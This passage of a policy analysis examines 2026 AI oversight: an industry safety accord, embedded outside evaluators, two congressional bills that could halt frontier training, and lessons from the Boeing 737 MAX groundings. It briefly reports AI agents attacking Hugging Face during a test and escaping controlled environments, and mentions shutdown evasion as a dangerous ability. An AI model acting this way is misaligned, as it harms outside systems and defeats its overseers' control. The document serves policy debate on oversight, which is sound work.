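- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them;
- give a committee of independent directors responsibility for overseeing the controls and making sure that somebody fixes any faults.

The accord covers training but does not limit it, so a company could pass its audit while training ever larger models, as in Illinois. The signatories agreed to meet to develop common standards, but the accord does not set up a common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments includes publishing their findings, so rivals would learn little about whether a company had slowed down.

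The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so breaking it carries no legal penalty either. In the earlier arithmetic, outside auditors might raise the chance of detection, but a company that was caught would lose mainly through bad publicity, and only if the findings became public. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also sees a loophole in the audit clause and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from stricter requirements for auditors.

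The accord can't do what a binding limit would do, but it could still replace one politically. Its backers presented it as such a substitute. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, and Trump described the approach as self-policing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the commitments should "give people more confidence" in the technology. Dickens listed this kind of reassurance among the things that could make a pause less likely.

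Trump rejected a slowdown about two weeks before he signed the accord, so it cannot have caused that decision, though it gave him something to offer people who wanted action. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order on government access to new models and describes the accord as a move towards lighter oversight, while calls for regulation were growing.

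The text also allows for legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps". By December, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models was among the leading proposals in Congress, according to the Associated Press. Companies that have publicly called such checks critical will find it harder to oppose a law requiring them. But the summer's hacking incidents had already given legislators a reason to want audits, so the accord may not have influenced the proposals. The law that the accord makes easier to pass would require audits but still let companies train models.

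### What the companies have done since

Anthropic carried out the first of Amodei's steps in October. Six METR employees now have offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may object to these publicly without revealing what they cover.

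This arrangement followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company also treats details of training and computing power as commercial secrets. A rival would want those details before slowing down. METR might get around this by publishing only whether Anthropic had kept to a limit, but rivals would then have to trust METR.

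The size of the team is another weakness. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he called the arrangement a pilot and argued that the number of evaluators should grow with the models' capabilities. Anthropic also still decides whom to admit. In September, White reported that the company had chosen not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing.

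There has been less progress on the other two steps. The American and Chinese governments have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which falls far short of a limit on training. For coordination within the industry, Amodei (2026) looked to Congress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlined a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei wanted federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

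Mowshowitz welcomed these positions but doubted that the checks would be strict enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argued that companies could game the risk reports and that evaluators had not received the full employee-like access they were promised. He also noted that Anthropic had written a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. An auditor who checked only that framework could miss a breach of the company's stronger voluntary promises.

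Amodei wrote in the same November essay that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, valued the technology's benefits and believed companies could build it safely. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined. Reliable verification could ease the fear that other states would continue development, but it would not address Amodei's other two reasons. Better audits are therefore more likely to persuade people who oppose a pause because they distrust their rivals than people who think development should continue anyway.

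## Two bills in Congress: audits that can trigger a halt, and a halt that lasts until rules exist

Congress already had two bills that would let the federal government stop frontier training when Amodei asked it in November to write audits and speed limits into law. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let developers keep training unless an official finds that a particular model poses an imminent danger. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would stop advanced development at once and keep it stopped until a new federal department had rules in place.

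### One model under the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It sets the same threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, and counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards it.

Take a company that earned $30 billion and spent $40 billion on AI over the past three years. It trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, so the model crosses the threshold during the later stage. The company's revenue and spending put it in the Act's top tier, which covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Once all the duties are in force, the path to a suspension runs as follows:

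1. The company files a disclosure statement with the Department of Commerce. Developing a frontier model without one costs $10,000 a day.
2. It publishes a safety framework that meets minimum requirements set by Commerce and covers in-house use as well as release. An outside auditor checks every year whether the company follows it.
3. The company also hires a verifier, an outside organisation with a licence from Commerce, which assesses whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier has access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It reports at least every six months, and within seven days if new abilities in a model overturn an earlier finding.
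4. During the reinforcement learning, the verifier finds that the model can shut down power grids unaided and that the company can't reliably contain it. If the verifier concludes that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
5. The Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or in-house use, in whole or in part. Unless the order says otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

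The verifier does more than the Illinois auditor, who checks only whether a company has followed its own plan. But safeguards count as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A 1% chance of catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 billion, so the model passes, while a 3% chance costs $300 billion and the model fails. A verifier who doubled the estimate of the benefits would pass the model even at 3%. Dickens, who wants proof of safety first, would presumably reject any test that lets benefits offset catastrophic risk.

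The company chooses its verifier, so a strict one may lose business. The Act partly offsets this by requiring Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards. This requirement doesn't apply if the verifier had identified the fault and recommended a fix that the company failed to make. Verifiers are immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

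After a referral, the Secretary only has to consider an order. The Secretary serves a president who has rejected a slowdown, so a verifier's referral might not lead to one. However, the Secretary can also act without a referral, and the legal test may be easier to meet than its name suggests. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of, for example, more than 50 deaths. A government lawyer could argue that the risk has to exist now but the deaths could be years away.

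As under California's law, the attorney general could also enforce any promise in the framework to stop training, but only until the company removed the promise. Under this bill, the attorney general could use a court order and fines of up to $1 million a day.

### How long a suspension can last

The Secretary first issues a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. The table shows the latest dates if the company takes all the time allowed to request a hearing.

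| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the outcome of that hearing |
| 44 | Last full day to replace the provisional order with a final one |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

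A company can shorten this schedule by requesting a hearing on day 1. The Secretary must then decide by day 31, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the company could therefore resume training until new facts emerged.

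At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, though an officer the Secretary appoints may preside. Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it, so a company could lose up to 45 days of work, about four times the length of OpenAI's September pause, before any judge considered the evidence. The federal district court in Washington can then set aside the final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

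A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new written finding based on current facts, and the Secretary must lift the order once the danger has passed. Suspending one model for a year would take a final order and three renewals. Suspending one model at each of five companies for a year would take 20 written findings, each specific to the model. The power therefore suits an emergency involving one developer much better than a general pause, which rests on fears about the whole industry.

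The penalties are heavy enough to matter even to the largest developers. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks one risks ten years in prison.

### What the bill takes from the state laws

Many of the FRONTIER Act's provisions come from state law. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as New York and Illinois do, and its annual audit requirement is nearly identical to Illinois's. Obernolte added a power to halt training that none of those state laws contains.

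This is better evidence of reinforcement than the order of events alone. Public alarm might explain why a Republican wrote such a bill in 2026, but not why he built it from these particular parts. The 74-page text is dated 22 July, within a week of Hugging Face's disclosure that it had been attacked, and probably took longer than that to write. Earlier causes of alarm, such as Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview, could still have encouraged him.

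The same bill would displace the state laws it borrows from. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who backs the bill, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause is meant to displace.

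This preemption would take effect immediately, but many of the federal duties would start later. If the Act became law on 1 July 2027, the clause would apply that day. Commerce would have until late December to write its main rules, and companies would have until July 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. If Commerce licensed its first verifier in March 2028, the largest developers would need one by March 2029. Companies would have to publish reports on new models from the start, and the Secretary could issue emergency orders immediately. But Illinois, whose audits are due to begin in January 2028, would go without them for about six months until the federal audits replaced them.

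Preemption would also restrict state pauses, though less completely. A state could not make training conditional on certification or approval by an outside body, because the clause covers such requirements. The clause might not cover a plain ban on training, because a ban involves no disclosure, audit or report. Developers would probably still argue in court that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

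The emergency power would be the federal government's only lawful way to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would apply to every agency and expressly to the president, and a developer could sue over any other federal action taken on that ground. Officials worried about an imminent catastrophe could no longer use the export controls that forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in June. They would have a clearer power to stop training, but it would come with deadlines and hearings that export controls do not require.

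Another clause weakens the Act over time by letting Commerce raise the computation threshold but not lower it. If the computation needed to train a model keeps falling threefold each year, an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 7 × 10^25 next year. That is below the threshold, so the Secretary would have no emergency power over it.

### Whether the law should govern use or development

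The FRONTIER Act lets states regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, as long as they impose no duties on developers concerning training, testing or release. This division is part of a longer debate over whether law should govern the use of AI or its development. Obernolte's office had brought that debate into Congress in June with a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

Regulating use has some clear advantages. The same model can help a chemist design a medicine or a fraudster write convincing emails, and a law against fraud applies to the fraudster whatever software was involved. Courts and consumer agencies already know how to enforce such laws. Rules on training must use indirect measures of danger, such as the amount of computation, which Ball and Ramakrishnan found hard to measure and a poor guide to ability. Because a developer usually trains one model for the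 whole country, the state with the strictest training rules could in practice set policy for the other 49.

The incidents of summer 2026 are the strongest evidence against regulating only the use of AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when the only user was the developer. Anthropic's experiment with flawed training environments is further evidence. Punishment after the event works poorly for the largest harms. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason for caution. Regulating only use would also hinder Dickens's routes towards a pause, because governments barred from regulating development won't gain the staff, records or legal powers that a pause requires.

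How much a law preempts also depends on how broadly it defines AI. The June draft covers systems that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data, which includes ordinary spam filters. A clause that displaced state rules on developing AI under that definition would affect far more than frontier models. The FRONTIER Act is narrower because it displaces only duties concerning catastrophic risk.

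Obernolte's July bill largely limits states to regulating the use of AI, but it gives the federal government power over AI development, including the power to halt it. Anyone who believes the law should never regulate development has reason to oppose that power. Supporters of a pause have reason to oppose the limits on states, which acted years before Congress did.

### A halt that ends when a department has rules

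Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

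The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their description of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the planned bill, included AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their press release on the bill's introduction, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead referred to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also included AI able to disempower humanity or overthrow the government.

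The difference could decide whether products already on sale are legal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill. The company's president said Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A model that matched people across a broad range of tasks would be covered by the first description but perhaps not the second. The reach of the temporary pause is even less clear, because neither summary defines which systems count as "advanced".

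A ban based on abilities also requires someone to measure them. A developer can plan how much computation a training run will use, but may learn only by testing the finished model that it outperforms people in most fields. The bill would therefore rely on some of the same testing and monitoring as deployment-side rules. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor models throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It could also order developers to disconnect a system from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

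Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as forced dissolution, in which a company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business. Such penalties would deter large companies far more than the fines in the state laws, but they could make staff afraid to report that a model had exceeded the legal limit.

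The pause, like the "regulatory" pause Manheim proposed in 2023, would last until the new regulator was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

### Who gains from delay

Under the Ban Act, developers would lose money for as long as the department had no rules, so they would want it to start work quickly. They would press the Senate to confirm its head and Congress to fund its staff, whereas industries facing regulation usually prefer delay. The halt would also give developers a reason to prefer weak rules if those were faster to write. If adequate rules took two years and weak ones six months, the weak rules would let developers resume training 18 months sooner.

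A president who opposed the pause could shorten it by staffing the department with officials who agreed. These officials would only need to produce rules and a review process that courts accepted as meeting the law. Sanders presumably expects stricter regulators, but the Act would give the job to whichever administration was in office when it passed.

People who want a lasting halt would have the opposite incentive. If senators refused to confirm a head, or Congress provided no money, the pause could continue without anybody showing that AI was still dangerous. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, for example, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until 2013. Barnett's warning that temporary moratoria can become permanent applies to this design. A fixed end date would remove that risk, but developers would then gain by delaying the rules until the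 pause expired.

Delays in licensing verifiers would help developers under the FRONTIER Act. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers, and the duty to hire one would start only once the first licence is issued. If the Secretary never filled the post, the largest developers might never need a verifier, and the 72-hour referrals would not happen. The states would lose their powers anyway. The Secretary could still issue emergency orders, but with less information about which models needed them.

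Sanders had already proposed a halt in March, before the summer's incidents, to press for new laws. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions, including federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses and a local right to reject new data centres. One of the laws would also have to state that it ends the moratorium.

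| | FRONTIER Act | Ban Act | Data-centre bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| If officials do nothing | Training continues | Advanced development stays paused | Construction stays stopped |
| What changes this | A finding about a particular model | A working department with rules and a review process | New laws that expressly end the halt |
| Who gains from delay | Developers | People who want a long pause | Opponents of new data centres |
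| If nobody staffs the new agency | Possibly no verifiers, but emergency orders remain | The pause has no end | No effect, since Congress ends the halt |

The data-centre bill would not stop training at existing sites. It defines AI data centres partly by a power capacity above 20 megawatts. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a 20-megawatt site could train a model to the 10^26 threshold in about seven months. By limiting how fast training could grow, the bill would also limit the size of any compute overhang.

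The bill also addresses relocation by requiring the Commerce Department to block exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. Few if any countries have laws that meet every condition, so this could amount to a nearly worldwide ban on such US exports. The effect on rivals would depend on how much hardware they could make themselves.

Both of Sanders's bills are meant to produce deployment-side rules by using a halt to create demand for them. This reverses Dickens's question. Aroneanu argues for a halt on the same logic. But the data-centre bill's conditions bind Congress only politically, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. Companies might find it cheaper to lobby for repeal than for federal approval of their products.

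### The bills and the incoming Congress

All these bills expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Ban Act was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it. According to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. Whichever party controls the new Congress, Trump can veto the bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

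The Ban Act serves a purpose even without passing. The Los Angeles Times described it as a sign of how progressive Democrats were approaching AI before the 2028 presidential campaign, and reported that possible candidates were hurrying to publish their own plans. Current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, also endorsed the bill. Their support suggests that some of the staff who had asked for the ability to slow down would accept a mandatory halt.

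A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, falls between the two main bills. S. 2938 would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers that refused to take part could not deploy advanced systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The threshold for an advanced system is again 10^26 operations, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket.

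The bill would let developers keep training while they took part, so it is a deployment-side rule. But it is explicitly meant to prepare for stronger measures. LegisTrack, another tracker, says the test results would give Congress evidence for considering further regulation, including national intervention if AI approaches superintelligence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Of the current proposals, this one comes closest to Dickens's idea that tests might reveal the need for a pause, and it would give the results to Congress, which could vote for one.

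The summer's incidents widened support for this kind of oversight. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The incidents don't explain Sanders's own support for halts, because his data-centre bill came months earlier. Its findings cite the 2023 open letter and statements by AI executives, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined.

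Most adults in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, which helps anyone proposing to slow it. But very few people in the September survey wanted AI stopped completely. That is a problem for Irreplaceable, Aroneanu's campaign to halt frontier development, and less of one for Sanders, whose bill would permanently ban only superintelligence. A power to suspend one dangerous model might be easier to defend than either proposal, though neither poll tested support for it.

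Support for one bill does not imply support for the other. Amodei's November proposals overlap with the FRONTIER Act on audits and outside evaluators, but conflict with its preemption clause and with any pause. Pause advocates face a harder choice, because the FRONTIER Act would create the first general federal power to suspend a model's training, but supporting it would mean giving up the state laws and trusting an administration that opposes slowing down. Lawmakers were still divided over preemption in December, and it may divide the camps more than the emergency power does.

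The order in which the bills passed would also matter. If the FRONTIER Act came first, the new department could use the Act's licensed verifiers and register of developers to write rules faster and end a later pause sooner. This would make a pause more acceptable to legislators who fear it would never end, but less attractive to campaigners who hope it would last.

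## Aviation: certification, grounding and production limits

Aviation has long used the approach behind the FRONTIER Act's emergency order. Companies may carry on a dangerous activity under set conditions, and an official can stop one aircraft type at short notice. Since 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has twice grounded versions of Boeing's 737 MAX. It has also limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing may build each month.

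### Approval, monitoring and test flights

Before an airline can carry passengers on a new aircraft, its manufacturer needs three approvals from the FAA:

- A type certificate covers the design. The manufacturer has to show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets published standards. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be extremely unlikely, in practice about one in a billion per flight hour.
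- A production certificate covers the factory, which must be able to turn out aircraft that match the approved design.
- An airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft and confirms that it is safe to operate.

Scrutiny continues once the aircraft is in service. Airlines and manufacturers must report certain failures, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. The board is independent of the FAA and does not approve aircraft, so it has no earlier decision to defend. If the FAA finds a design unsafe, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to inspect or change every aircraft of that type. An emergency directive can forbid further flights until the work is done. In an air-safety emergency, the head of the FAA can also issue an order that takes effect immediately.

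A new design has to fly before anyone can show that it is safe, so the FAA issues experimental certificates for research and for testing a design against the standards. The holder can't carry paying passengers or cargo, and test flights must be over open water or sparsely populated areas with little other air traffic. Experimental flight is the closest parallel in aviation to AI training. A developer may fly an unproven aircraft, but only where a failure would hurt few outsiders. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois set no comparable rule on where or how a developer may run an unproven model.

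### Two crashes and a grounding

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017, as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly.

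The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this worked at Boeing. In 2013 one of these employees accepted a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. In 2016 a warning about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation stayed inside the company. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, but Boeing was not required to tell the FAA about the test.

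Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, the case reflects worse on certification than a breach of the rules would, because an aircraft could meet them and still have a fatal flaw.

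On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. About a week later the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond. In December FAA staff estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet would have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

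The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which was due by July 2019. The estimate of fifteen crashes may have seemed to allow time for this, since over, say, 45 years it averages one crash every three years, with fewer at first while the fleet was small. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft over the next few months. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people.

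China grounded the MAX the next day, and the European Union did the day after. According to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*, about 40 countries had barred it by the time Canada did on 13 March, and the United States followed within hours. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA orders 737 Max planes grounded* (2019) reported that the FAA had found "no basis" for a grounding the day before. Daniel Elwell, the agency's acting head, told reporters that "we would not take action until we had data" (Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019)).

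The new data came from refined satellite tracking, which showed that the Ethiopian flight had followed a path very like Lion Air's, and from the wreckage, which showed how the aircraft was configured just after take-off. In the FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), Elwell did not have to prove a shared cause and claimed only that these similarities made one possible.

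The order had no end date, unlike the 90-day suspensions in the FRONTIER Act. The FAA would change or lift the order once it found that the emergency no longer required it. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate, a heavier penalty than most fines. AI developers hold no comparable licence for a regulator to revoke.

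Under the order, Boeing could still fly aircraft without passengers for storage or repairs, get experimental certificates to test its design changes, and keep building aircraft. It had about 400 finished aircraft in storage when it chose to suspend MAX production in January 2020. A grounding therefore resembles an AI release delay more than a training pause.

The FAA did not lift its grounding order on the Boeing 737 MAX until 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Many people had expected a quick software fix, but reviewers kept finding other faults. Boeing had to separate some wiring and change the MCAS flight-control software so that it compared both sensors, activated only once per event and left pilots enough control to override it. Airlines had to test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service, and pilots had to train in a simulator. European regulators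 did not clear the aircraft until January 2021.

### A limit on production without a halt

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off in mid-flight from an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a longer version of the MAX. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same panel. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) records that each aircraft could fly again after inspection and any repairs, under a procedure the agency had to approve first. It approved the procedure on 24 January, after studying the results of the first 40 inspections.

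That day the FAA (2024) also refused to let Boeing raise MAX production or open new production lines until it had resolved its quality problems. In *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers*, Insinna, Shepardson and Barrington (2024) called this an unprecedented intervention in production schedules. Boeing could continue at its existing rate, which became a limit of 38 aircraft a month.

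| Measure | What it stopped | What carried on | What ended or eased it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency directive, November 2018 | No flights | Flights and deliveries, with new guidance for pilots | The 2019 grounding overtook it |
| Grounding, March 2019 | All MAX passenger flights | Production and test flights | A changed design and new pilot training |
| Grounding, January 2024 | Flights by 171 737-9s | Flights by other MAX aircraft | Inspection and repair of each aircraft |
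| Production limit, January 2024 | Growth beyond 38 aircraft a month | Production up to the limit | FAA reviews of Boeing's factories |

A six-week audit then found failures in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing and handled parts. The FAA gave the company 90 days to write a plan to correct them and began weekly meetings to check its progress. The plan also had to address the findings of an expert panel that Congress required in a 2020 law after the two crashes. Since 2019, the FAA itself had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, so its inspectors saw each aircraft before delivery.

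The FAA raised the limit to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. According to AviationPros, Boeing tested its system at a rate of 47 a month, and the FAA accepted that rate in May 2026 after a further review. Governments could raise computation limits in similar steps after a training pause.

It is harder to say how much the limit slowed Boeing. Before the accident the company had told suppliers to expect faster production later that quarter, as AJOT reported, so the FAA blocked an actual plan. But Fortune (2025) noted that output in 2024 fell well below the ceiling, and a strike also interrupted production that year. In October 2026 Boeing was still struggling to build 47 a month reliably. It had put off the next increase, to 52, until the second half of 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in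 2027* (2026). For much of the period, then, factory problems held production down more than the limit did. The limit may still have helped by removing any reward for speeding up production before fixing those problems.

The FAA limited how many aircraft Boeing could build from an existing design but left it free to develop new designs. The equivalent for AI would be a cap on how many customers a finished model may serve. A limit on the pace of frontier training would be closer to rationing new aircraft designs, which the FAA has not tried, although it has become slower to approve them. In August 2026 it certified another version of the 737 MAX, the MAX-7, after almost a decade of review in which FAA staff carried out or directly reviewed much of the safety-critical work (FAA, 2026).

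### How approval helped the halts, and where it delayed one

Congress gave the FAA its emergency powers long before the Boeing 737 MAX existed, so alarm about the crashes can't explain why the agency had them. This suggests that pauses and deployment rules reinforce each other, because officials who wanted to stop the aircraft, unlike supporters of an AI pause, did not have to wait for legislation.

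Alarm may explain the timing of the 737 MAX grounding. In December 2018 the FAA had a forecast of 15 more fatal crashes and knew that MCAS had played a part in the first. It grounded the fleet only after a second crash and about 40 foreign bans. Until then, its directive to pilots had substituted for a grounding, because officials believed the directive would control the danger until the new software was ready. Dickens's fear that weak rules reassure people is usually about voters and legislators, but in this case the directive may have reassured the FAA itself.

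The foreign groundings also show that a country can ground an aircraft quickly without having fully certified it itself. China and the European Union had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the MAX, yet they acted earlier and on less evidence than the FAA, which was among the last to ground it. Five years later the FAA grounded the 737-9 within a day of an accident that killed nobody, using powers it had held all along. Experience may have lowered its threshold for grounding, though the second halt was also far cheaper, since each inspection took only four to eight hours.

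The approval system did more to end the halts. In 2024 officials had an approved design that they considered safe, and an aircraft could fly again once it matched that design. In 2019 the design itself was at fault, and finding and testing a fix took 20 months, whereas the 2024 halt ended in less than three weeks. Even in 2019, the FAA had engineering standards for judging the changes. A training pause prompted by misaligned models would resemble the 2019 grounding, but without agreed standards for deciding when the fault was gone.

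Both groundings were narrow, and neither led to a moratorium on building aircraft. The FAA stopped nearly all civilian flying for two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but because of terrorism rather than aircraft design. In 2019 American Airlines used the MAX for 85 of its 6,700 daily departures, about 1.3%, and could put passengers on other aircraft. Halting one AI model would similarly cause little disruption for customers who could switch to another, but halting all frontier training would leave developers no such alternative.

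Few people had reason to want a wider halt, because flying was already very safe. Certification probably contributed to that safety, so it reduced both the need for a moratorium and the demand for one. Accident records provide independent evidence of whether certification made flying safer or only made people feel safer. The aviation case therefore supports combining standing rules with targeted halts, but it can't show whether rules would weaken support for a general halt that was needed.

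### Amodei's aviation model for AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that lawmakers should model AI regulation on agencies such as the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If a model presented unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. A public agency or government-authorised private evaluators could do the testing.

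Amodei had backed transparency laws, including SB 53, on the theory that they would produce the evidence needed for stricter rules later. By June he thought it was time for binding rules. Supporters of light rules hope for this progression, but the main reason he gave was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, not any report filed under those laws.

The powers he described concern the release of models. His essay has no clear counterpart to the experimental certificate, which governs how a manufacturer may operate an aircraft before approval, although he did want companies to protect their models against theft. An agency that could only block releases would have had no power over the test from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a month later. Rules closer to aviation law would let developers run unproven models only in isolated facilities and would limit what the models could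 reach, just as test pilots must keep away from cities. OpenAI's decision to train its frontier models without internet access follows the same principle, but the company can reverse it.

Accidents are also a less useful guide in AI. Airlines fly the same design millions of times, carry flight recorders and report faults that hurt nobody. If a type completes a million flights without a fatal crash, its regulator can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3 in a million per flight. Twenty frontier models without a catastrophe would show only, with the same confidence, that the risk is below about 14% per model, even if all 20 were equally dangerous. Billions of uses of AI models provide plenty of data about common failures, but a more capable successor may fail in ways its predecessors could not. The FAA could still act after a second crash because neither crash threatened society as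 a whole, but a regulator that waited for two catastrophes of the kind Amodei fears might have no chance to act afterwards.

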